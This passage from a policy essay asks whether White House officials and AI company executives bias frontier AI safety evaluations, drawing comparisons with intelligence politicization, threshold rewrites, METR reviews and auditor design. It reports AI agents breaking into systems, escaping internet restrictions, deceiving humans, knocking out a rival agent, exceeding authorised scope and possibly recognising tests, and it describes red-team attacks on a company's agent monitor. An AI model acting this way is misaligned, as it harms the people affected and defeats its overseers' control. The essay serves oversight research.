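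Eight days later, the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters repeated the report in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department. The Information's source, a White House official, attributed the move to poor coordination with Commerce and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions about AI. A Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre, so the White House may not have taken control entirely against the department's wishes.

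On 8 November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the October plan in another form, but the story doesn't connect the two. Its two sources were former officials who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It said that Trump had asked his technology advisers for a report on risks and would ensure continued American leadership.

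An informal reporting line lets a White House official who dislikes a finding telephone the person writing the assessment. Without it, the official would have to go through the Commerce Department or NIST, where somebody could object or keep a record of the request.

Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The export controls support the claim about prominence. The centre was independent enough to run its own tests in June, but the people deciding on the controls seem to have paid little attention to those tests. There is little reason to corrupt an evaluator that has no influence, but its warnings also have no effect. Pillar describes intelligence chiefs facing the same trade-off.

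Nothing published so far shows that the centre has received extra money, and its regular budget is still $10 million. Its new supervisors have not been secure in their jobs either, since Cairncross lost his in November. An unnamed source told the Wall Street Journal that Trump supported firing him because he lacked the credentials for the work, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. His successor, Kirsten Davies, was the Pentagon's chief information officer and had previously run cybersecurity for large companies. She may understand test results better than he did, which would also make her better able to identify parts of an assessment to question.

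### Politicization or neglect?

Rovner's two conditions for pressure are a public commitment and strong opposition at home. Trump made a public commitment when he created the Super Intelligence Force to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) quotes him. In September, Clayton rejected calls to pause AI development, arguing that other countries would carry on. An official finding that a leading American model was too dangerous to release would have made both positions harder to defend.

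The opposition grew during the year. In June most of the resistance the Journal described came from inside the administration and from AI companies. By the autumn the public was anxious about AI agents that had escaped their developers' control, and some industry leaders were asking for a slower pace. Democrats then won control of Congress, starting in January. They have already accused the administration of being too slow to explain recent technological outages and too deferential to technology companies. On Rovner's theory, pressure on findings about American models should therefore have been stronger in October than in June.

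The White House tightened its hold on the centre in October, but it had taken the most drastic reported step, the publication order, in June. The order also fits the theory badly, because a White House that wanted the centre's public support would have it publish reassuring reports about American models, not tell it to keep quiet.

The reports on Chinese models fit much better. Lutnick was publicly committed to American dominance, some people doubted that the lead would last, and he cited a technical agency to answer them. Budd's letter, which praised the agency for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones, shows that at least one senator took its work seriously. This is evidence of a motive and of public use, but the findings themselves may have been accurate. The GLM-5.2 report found only a narrow American lead, which suggests that staff were willing to publish results that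 made Lutnick's claim of dominance less impressive.

Rovner's theory also can't easily predict the direction of political pressure when leaders want conflicting things. The leaders in Rovner's cases usually knew what they wanted. Johnson, for example, wanted a low count of enemy fighters. The Trump administration wanted American companies to win, which favoured reassuring findings, but after Mythos it also feared what their models could do. Bessent and Cairncross pushed for more attention to security, while Sacks and his allies pushed for faster releases.

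The order to stop publishing therefore looks mostly like a struggle over authority. As far as anyone has reported, it covered alarming and reassuring assessments alike, so it would not have biased them. If officials later made exceptions for Chinese models because those results were useful, that would be cherry-picking. It could become politicization if staff inferred from it which findings were welcome.

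Under his own rules of evidence, Rovner would probably have to leave the centre out of his list of cases on the available evidence, as he left out the dispute over Robert Gates. Nobody has published a paper trail of pressure on a finding, and no source has publicly accused the White House of changing one. Outsiders also can't look for an abrupt change of method or hidden dissent in assessments they have never seen.

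### The British comparison

Political leaders control UK AISI too. British ministers dropped "Safety" from its name in February 2025, four months before Lutnick did the same in Washington. UK AISI is at least as close to the head of government as the American centre was before October. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation in other parts of government.

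It has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The Associated Press gives a larger funding gap, mainly because Transformer counts a temporary loan that brings the American centre's funds to about $15 million this year.

UK AISI has also published more. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American centre. Until 2026, however, UK AISI's published evaluations covered only American systems. The former official writing in Just Security complains that such selectivity let Chinese developers escape scrutiny. Nobody seems to have shown that ministers chose which systems to evaluate, but British readers who relied on those reports would have learned only about the dangers of American models.

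The comparison suggests that being close to political leaders does not by itself stop an evaluator from publishing unwelcome findings, which agrees with Rovner's findings on intelligence agencies. But British ministers have less reason to interfere. Most models UK AISI tests belong to American companies, so a finding that one is unsafe doesn't contradict a British promise to dominate the technology. Ministers presumably want good relations with those companies, but they have staked less on any particular model. UK AISI's reports show that it will publish flaws in foreign products, but not what would happen if a finding threatened a policy on which a prime minister had staked an election.

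### Whether anyone changed a finding

The administration has replaced the American centre's director and has reportedly decided what the centre may publish and who its staff report to. There is no public evidence that anyone altered a test result or rewrote a verdict. The Associated Press reports that critics fear findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry, but it gives no example. The reported publication order is evidence of muting, but not of alteration.

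The lack of an example is some evidence that no findings have been doctored, because people close to the centre have told reporters about Burns's removal, the withdrawn announcement, the publication order and the reporting lines. Someone who knew of a doctored finding would probably have mentioned that too. They would have been less likely to notice or mention a softened adjective or a test that staff decided not to run. The informal reporting line is also recent, so there has been little time for anyone to misuse it or for news of misuse to get out.

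Congress could find out more than reporters have. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand the centre's drafts and its correspondence with the White House. The assessments of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would be a good place to start, because the government reversed its decision on those models within three weeks. If the centre's written judgement stayed the same, that would support the view that officials ignored it. If it changed when the policy did, investigators would need to find out whether Anthropic had fixed something in the meantime and who had asked for the new wording.

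## Have company leaders' preferences shaped their own safety verdicts?

A chief executive controls the company's safety testing from the start, whereas White House officials had to replace a director and rearrange reporting lines to get control of the American testing centre. The people who want to sell a model also set its launch date, write the thresholds and employ the people who test it. Brundage and colleagues describe this as companies "checking their own homework", and point out that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result.

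A company that has announced a launch can easily meet Rovner's two conditions for pressure. Its executives can also change what counts as a bad verdict by rewriting a threshold, much as the military command in Saigon changed who counted as an enemy fighter.

### Who makes the final decision

OpenAI's thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework. Under the version adopted in April 2025, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so this arrangement may change.

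Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi describes how Anthropic assessed the model of that name in February 2026. One team tested it, a second criticised the first team's work, and the results went to an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Thezvi complains that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could then decide whatever he wanted.

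A new version of the policy took effect later that month. In his review, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says that the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each veto big advances in capability. The trust's members are outsiders who have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. In April, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). These powers make it harder for one executive to impose a verdict, but thezvi notes that the company can change the policy at any time.

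### Dropping the pledge to pause

Anthropic committed in the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The company now publishes safety goals and regular reports on the risks from all its models.

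The old rules had been getting harder to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic must have begun rewriting the whole policy well before that, so the statement probably didn't prompt the rewrite. Models improving faster than the tests may have led to both.

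A preference for continuing rather than pausing plainly shaped the new rule. Anthropic could defend that preference, since a company that pauses alone may only let less careful rivals take the lead. It also announced the change, and anyone could compare the two versions. Critics did so, including the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose complaints appear in thezvi's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The decision was about how much risk to accept, and it did not change the evaluators' findings.

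Dropping the pledge may even have reduced the pressure on evaluators. If a verdict of "threshold reached" could halt the company, everyone who works there has a strong reason to want the other verdict. If that verdict only requires more safeguards, evaluators can give it more easily. Anthropic's treatment of CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, is consistent with this. The company admits that it is hard to tell whether a model has reached CB-1, but it treats recent models as if they had and already has the matching safeguards in place. The world could still be more dangerous without the pledge, even if evaluators' reports became more honest.

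### Moving a threshold

Rewriting a threshold can change the verdict even if every test result stays the same. CB-2 is Anthropic's threshold for help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model used to reach it by significantly helping people who wanted to make such weapons. Since 26 May 2026, a model has had to substitute for the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, points out that this is strictly harder. In its policy, Anthropic called the change a revision, but in that model's system card it called the change a clarification. A reader who believed the system card would think that "not reached" still meant what it had meant in April.

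In April Anthropic had also reworded its threshold for AI research. The old wording, about compressing two years of progress into one, could have meant that AI doubled either the rate at which capabilities improved or researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the first meaning and said that the substance had not changed significantly. Doubling the rate of improvement is probably harder than doubling productivity, because progress also depends on computing power.

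Both changes made it easier to judge a threshold "not reached", but Anthropic publicly logged them on its website and listed updates to both thresholds near the start of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

### What employees have complained about

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. One employee complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers were getting days instead of months. These reports suggest that launch dates limited how much evidence OpenAI collected, but they don't establish that anyone rewrote a finding.

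Anthropic missed a testing deadline by three days, then in October 2024 extended the permitted gap between rounds of tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter gap produced rushed work. It also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic methods of drawing out what a model could do. Fewer, slower tests may well be better, but here too the company was free to relax a rule it had just broken.

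A more recent complaint came from David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. He had led the drafting of its current framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, so he would have been well placed to notice if verdicts were being distorted. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes his public essay at length. Robinson wrote that AI companies were not nearly careful enough. He wanted them to use safety experts from other fields, since he knew of no colleague who had worked on keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He also wanted new science, before anyone built much more capable systems, to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking.

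Neither demand accuses an executive of changing a finding. That is some evidence that OpenAI's executives did not routinely do so, though confidentiality may limit what Robinson can say. OpenAI also fired three safety researchers that week. Whatever the reason, such firings could make remaining staff more careful about what they write.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and new weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In the model's *System Card* (2026), the company concluded that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2, that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of research speed, and that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) was low. Each conclusion relies on earlier documents.

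Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold. The underlying evidence is therefore in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier. Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. In a separate exercise, five teams, two of which included specialists in plant disease, had 16 hours to plan a defence of crops against an engineered fungus.

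| Evidence on Mythos 5.1 | In favour of "reached" | In favour of "not reached" |
|---|---|---|
| Biology experts' ratings | The median was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time | No expert has yet given any model a 4 |
| Chemistry experts' ratings | Two compared it to a knowledgeable expert | A third gave it 0 |
| Crop exercise | Graders could not reliably tell generalists' plans from specialists' | The specialist teams scored slightly higher and noticed a problem the model had missed |
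| Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a new or enhanced agent | The model contributed substantially to the design | Reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible |

Under the old wording, many readers would have called this significant help. Seven of the nine participants who were asked said they could not have completed the crop task without the model. The firm that ran the exercise concluded that generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

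The case is closer under the new wording. The exercise involved a defensive task, and its specialists were not necessarily world-leading. Anthropic decided that the model still had too few new ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Experts observed these weaknesses, but no measurement showed that they were disqualifying. Anthropic wrote that they were "in our estimation", and it held this judgement with some uncertainty.

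Anthropic had explained away some of Claude Opus 5's biological abilities in a similar way in July. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi objected that a smart user would work around the model's weaknesses, for instance by stepping in when it wasted hours of an expensive experiment. This objection is weaker for Mythos 5.1, because each team in the crop exercise had someone skilled in using language models.

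Executives also had less to gain from a slanted verdict here than the threshold suggests. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was below CB-2 but still gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as its more powerful models.

### Has AI doubled the speed of research?

Anthropic rated Opus 5.5's research abilities as equal to or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1. It said Opus 5.5 had not crossed the threshold because the model was far from replacing the company's researchers and because internal measures did not show that AI had doubled the pace of development for a sustained period.

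The doubling has to be "AI-attributable", which nobody can measure directly, so Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without its own product. Suppose capabilities are improving 2.4 times as fast as they once did. If extra staff and computing power alone would have sped progress up 1.5 times, AI has contributed a factor of 1.6, which is below the threshold. If they would have sped it up only 1.1 times, AI's factor is about 2.2, and the company has crossed the threshold.

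Comparing the model with human researchers also takes judgement. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi writes that models had already reached the top of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company was going on "vibes". For Opus 4.6, it had relied on a survey of its employees when the tests could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Those employees know the work best, but they have an interest in the company's success, and Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public.

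Anthropic wrote that external testing of Opus 5.5 produced findings consistent with its conclusion. METR was one of the external testers (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). "Consistent" is a modest claim, since the same findings could also be consistent with a model just over the threshold.

Six weeks later METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic had shared a private version of the August Risk Report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 came later and were generally more capable, so METR's doubt probably applies to them too.

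This is close to the kind of case that would support the argument from ambiguity, because informed people disagreed about whether a model had crossed a threshold. It falls short because METR called the crossing only plausible and agreed about the risk, so accepting METR's reading might not have changed any decision.

METR had responded similarly to the previous Risk Report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR based its judgment of the risk partly on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its public report after the review. Anthropic may have been confident because of evidence it had left out, or because it wanted the answer to be true. METR reached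 the same answer partly from other evidence, which makes the first explanation more likely.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk during 2026. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still cited a "very low" alignment risk for Fable 5, but the August Risk Report changed the rating to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* adds that Mythos 5 shut down a rival in an experiment where several AI agents competed.

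The September system card carries the "low" rating over to Opus 5.5. The rating rests on a chain of claims in the Risk Report, including that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting everything a model does is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four reasons for this claim. It calls such misalignment "unlikely" given both its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests, and "somewhat unlikely" given both its experiments with deliberately bad training and how it trained these particular models.

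How strong four moderate reasons are together depends on whether they are independent. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance of such a flaw, and each reason cuts the odds to a third. If the reasons are independent, the chance falls to about 0.3%. If all four share a weakness, they may count for little more than one, and the chance falls only to about 8%. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. No test can determine how much to discount the reasons because of this, so someone has to decide.

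Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and they changed no conclusions after its comments. In thezvi's summary, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

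A wish to reassure people can't explain why Anthropic made its own rating worse. But the company's public statements have sometimes been more reassuring than its reports. Calvin complains that Anthropic told Congress the break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked this back. The Risk Report had treated the same kind of incident as a reason for more doubt. The launch announcement for Opus 5.5 praised its record score on an alignment audit but left out a finding in the system card that, in tests of AI agents without the usual extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. If these statements were slanted, the slant was in the presentation, and Anthropic still published the less flattering findings.

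### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

OpenAI has also reached verdicts that its executives had reason to dislike. Reuters reported that on 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September it placed Astra at that level, which it had not done with any earlier model. It began releasing the model two days later, but Axios reported that it planned to limit the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Later that month, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

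Clear evidence of what Astra could do may explain part of this. But uncertainty led OpenAI to be cautious in this case. In August it still said it could not rule out Critical, and it had already paused internal work with Astra that lacked stronger controls.

The company's rules also mattered, because a published threshold made it awkward for the company to say nothing. But they can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI had used similar thresholds for years and nobody has reported that one of them forced it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

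Public incidents explain the timing better. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks before the August statement, and another agent got around its internet restrictions about a week before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. After that, a reassuring verdict that proved wrong would have hurt the executives far more. The incidents may therefore have changed both the evidence and what the executives wanted to hear. If so, the Astra decisions show that company leaders don't always want reassurance, but not that the verdicts were independent of what leaders wanted.

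Calling Astra Critical also cost less than shelving a finished model, because OpenAI could still sell Astra with restrictions and the label advertised how powerful it was. Shelving a model meant giving up sales, so that decision is stronger evidence that an unwelcome test result can reach executives and change their plans.

### Do companies exaggerate the danger?

Some critics think AI companies slant their verdicts towards alarm. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning it was frightening governments into writing rules that would suit it. A month later Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that people who wanted regulatory capture were using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

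Leicht argues that if test results show current models are seriously dangerous, it is a scandal that companies release them, but if the results only hint at future danger, the dramatic language is overblown and people will discount later warnings. When he wrote this, around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, he believed the results only hinted at future danger. The break-ins of 2026 have since made it harder to dismiss the possibility that released models are seriously dangerous.

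Anthropic wants to influence regulation. It shared a draft bill with Congress that would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. But Calvin objects that the bill would have made it too hard for the government to block a model. A company that wanted lenient rules would have little reason to exaggerate the danger when talking to lawmakers.

Amodei answered Calvin by listing choices that had hurt the company in some way, including very strict filters on biology questions, the delayed release of Mythos and the clash with the Pentagon. Anthropic admits that the filters on Fable 5.1 block some harmless requests, which annoys paying customers. Amodei acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for every item. The delay of Mythos, for example, also brought publicity. Choices that hurt the company make pure showmanship less likely but don't rule it out.

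A better test is to compare a company's verdicts with those of outsiders who have seen the same evidence. If Anthropic were inflating the danger, METR should have found its models further from the thresholds than the company claimed. But METR saw extensive private data on automated research and thought the models might already have crossed a threshold in that area.

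## Which safeguards limit the pressure?

METR could check Anthropic's claims because Anthropic gave it private data and chose not to veto its reviews. A company can withdraw that cooperation when a finding is about to embarrass it. American intelligence agencies have tried for two decades to protect analysts with written rules, and the actions of the country's leaders since 2025 have shown how well those rules work under pressure.

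### Standards, dissents and an ombudsman

After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistakes about Iraq's weapons, Congress passed a law in 2004 to make intelligence analysis more objective. Intelligence Community Directive 203 contains the detailed standards, and *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) describes how they are supposed to work. Curlee is a former CIA analyst who served on the National Security Council under both Biden and Trump.

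The directive mainly addresses ambiguous evidence. It requires analysts to convey how sure they are, which makes it harder to present a close call as a certainty. It also lets a minority record its disagreement in footnotes.

Recorded dissents have a mixed history. Leaders can publish a version of the assessment that plays down the dissent, as with the doubts about Iraq's nuclear programme, or press the dissenters until they drop it, as in the dispute over enemy strength in Vietnam.

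The reforms also addressed dependence by creating an ombudsman, to whom analysts can complain without going through their bosses. But Curlee gives no example of an ombudsman reversing a leader's change, and a complaint can easily come too late. In Baghdad in March 2005, she writes, a general used her laptop to delete a graph that showed attacks rising, an hour before he was due to speak to the president. An ombudsman could have investigated afterwards, but would have needed a saved copy of her original slides to prove what the general had removed.

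The directive also encourages competing analysis. A second team can challenge shared assumptions by arguing for the interpretation that the first team rejected. As Team B showed, this works badly if a leader can fill the second team with people whose views are already known.

### What leaders did to the rules

In early 2025 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, whether Venezuela's government had directed the gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. Curlee passed on the request herself. A finding that it had would have helped the administration defend its use of a 1798 law against foreign enemies. The council found that it had not. According to Curlee, the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the finding. He refused, and Gabbard dismissed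 him and another senior analyst.

This direct pressure failed to change the finding. But the dismissals may influence later findings, because anyone who drafts an assessment for the council knows what happened to the people who gave the last unwelcome answer.

On 20 February 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the agency to retract or substantially revise 19 reports, saying they fell short of analytic standards and were not independent of politics. In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, Stabile (2026) examines one of them, a 2021 report on women's growing role in white supremacist propaganda and recruitment, and argues that later events support it, since an American woman who did such work for a terrorist group received a 30-year prison sentence in 2025.

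Former officials who read the three reports the CIA released found no bias or shoddy work, and suggested that the reports reflected the priorities of earlier administrations. This is only a partial defence, because earlier leaders might have slanted the choice of topics. But withdrawing a sound report would not correct that. Ratcliffe acted after a review by the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, so presidential appointees judged whether analysts had been independent of politics.

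Trump also revoked the security clearances of 51 former intelligence officers on his first day back in office, and Gabbard revoked 37 more in August 2025. Many careers depend on a clearance. The law lets people appeal to a panel if they believe they lost theirs in retaliation for whistleblowing, but the agency head can ignore the panel's conclusion. Curlee adds that the administration fired the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency because his agency's assessments of bomb damage contradicted the president.

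The administration says it is restoring objectivity. Curlee accepts that Ratcliffe found real problems in the agencies' assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, including a rushed schedule and the inclusion of a disputed dossier over senior analysts' objections. She replies that a bipartisan Senate committee had endorsed the assessment, and that a proper review did not require officers to lose their livelihoods. Curlee is a committed critic, and her claim that the dismissals have silenced other analysts is a reasonable inference with little evidence available to confirm it, since analysts who keep quiet rarely leave a record of doing so.

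The standards still helped readers notice what a document left out. In July 2026 the White House released a CIA note that appeared to support Trump's claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election. The note had no date, no named office and no description of its sources. Curlee could point to these omissions because readers know from the agencies' standards what to look for, and because another CIA note in the same release included all three.

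Directive 203 binds analysts much more tightly than their leaders, who can rewrite it or cite it as a reason for withdrawing a report. Curlee wants Congress to put the standards into law, require written reasons for any retraction, and have the ombudsman report to Congress. Leaders could still overrule analysts, but no longer in secret. She doubts any reform would restrain an administration willing to bend the law. AI companies can change their rules even more easily, since Anthropic and OpenAI write, interpret and amend their own safety policies.

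### Deciding what counts before the test

Evaluators can limit the influence of preference by fixing thresholds and scoring rules before they see any results, as researchers did for the main outcome of the 2025 biology trial.

Leaders can get round a threshold by rewriting it between tests, as Anthropic did when it made its CB-2 threshold for new biological and chemical weapons stricter. Evaluators can also have good reasons to distrust a rule, as METR did with its standard method of scoring GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. METR handled this well by publishing the results of all three scoring methods.

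Developers could do the same with thresholds by reporting the next verdict under both the old and the new wording whenever they reword one. Anthropic could have told readers whether Claude Mythos 5.1 would have reached CB-2 under the company's April definition. Readers could then have separated the effect of the new wording from that of the model's abilities.

Fixing rules in advance helps much less with the lack of ground truth. Evaluators can decide beforehand that a 1% rate of deception is too high, but they still won't know whether a model that deceives people in 0.5% of tests would do so more often outside them.

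### Who appoints and pays the auditor

An AI equivalent of the new audit rules in Gujarat would be a body that collected fees from developers, assigned evaluators to models and had some of the tests repeated. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, based on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies.

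Political leaders could get round such a body by controlling who runs it. Public funding doesn't necessarily prevent this. Congress already funds the American testing centre, so its staff don't rely on developers for their pay, but the White House was still able to force out its director.

Conflict-of-interest rules still let the developer hire its evaluator, but they limit whom it can hire or at least make ties between the two public. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties. They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard terms that would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, covers conflicts of interest in its AEF-1 standard.

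Such rules would have exposed OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath much sooner. They do less about an evaluator's hope of being invited back, which involves no shares or fees. And if evaluators adopt a standard for themselves, developers still don't have to hire someone who follows it.

Using several evaluators with separate funding would make each one less important to the developer, but the benefit depends on who decides which reports to release. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold, and each of three honest evaluators has an independent 30% chance of mistakenly clearing it. There is about a 66% chance that at least one of them clears the model, and a developer that chooses which reports to release could then release only the favorable ones. If all three reports must be released, the chance that they all clear the model is about 3%.

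| What happens to the three reports | Chance that the model appears safe |
|---|---|
| The developer publishes only the most favourable report | 66% |
| All three appear, and the majority decides | 22% |
| All three appear, and the model needs unanimous clearance | 3% |

A developer that can choose which report to publish is more likely to get a favourable one from three evaluators than from one, even if nobody is dishonest. If all three reports must be published, the extra evaluators make false reassurance less likely. They help less if they share a weakness, such as using tests that the model recognises. Requiring all three to agree that a model is safe also makes false alarms more likely.

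### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with roughly an employee's access but is employed by someone else. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, people from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

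This arrangement addresses secrecy by letting an outsider see material that a company would not share externally. It can also supply some of the missing ground truth about dispositions, because an evaluator who reads the records of agents doing real work for the company can see how they behave when they are not being tested.

Embedding evaluators in a company does less to reduce their dependence on the developer, which still decides whether to let them in. An executive could direct an evaluator's attention to well-run parts of the company, cite security to refuse a request, or decline to renew the arrangement. Evaluators may also come to share the outlook of the people they work beside. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly committed to hosting embedded evaluators, so stopping would be embarrassing, but no law requires them to continue.

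Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would close some of these gaps. Evaluators would work continuously, unlike Apollo Research, whose stay at OpenAI was limited to four months. They would receive whatever they asked for unless the company gave a specific reason for refusing. They could take serious concerns to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government agency if nobody dealt with them.

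### Publication and people who speak up

Charnock and colleagues also want embedded evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked, and the evaluator would tell readers if a deletion affected the conclusions. These terms are stronger than the usual confidential contract.

A duty to publish makes selective reporting harder, though it may also increase the pressure on evaluators. The duty would work better if it covered the evaluators' first written verdict as well as the final one, even if the first were published a year later. A developer could still comply with it while leaving unflattering findings out of its announcements, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5.5.

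Some pressure will leave no trace in a published report, so outsiders may learn of it only from staff. Staff who report it risk losing their jobs and perhaps valuable shares. The clearance appeals in American intelligence suggest that a right to complain offers little protection if the head of the organisation can ignore the result. Curlee proposes making the appeal panel's findings binding, and AI companies' staff would need a similarly independent judge.

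Even good whistleblower protection would mainly help someone who had seen an executive demand a change. An evaluator who watched a warning become gradually milder over five drafts might have no single act to report. Staff can also be mistaken, as some of Robert Gates's analysts may have been when they accused him of slanting their work. An investigator would need to see the drafts to judge whether such an accusation was correct.

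### The accord, the Illinois law and the bills

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and a board committee that receives the auditor's reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no legal force, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance.

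At a White House meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim to" have the board committee meet, according to CNA. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before settling the standards the auditor is supposed to check.

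An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with these requirements.

Two bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece from the newsletter amuse on X, the bill also includes rules on conflicts of interest and would have Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, review the market for verifiers every year. The other bill, H.R. 9363, would give the American testing centre the basis in law that it currently lacks.

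| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who sees the findings | Who can dismiss whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | The company | A committee of the company's board | The company can replace the auditor |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The company | The company | The company; the public can read the framework behind the audit | The company can hire another auditor the next year |
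| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The company, from licensed organisations | The company | The company; the public can read its framework | The government can revoke an auditor's licence |
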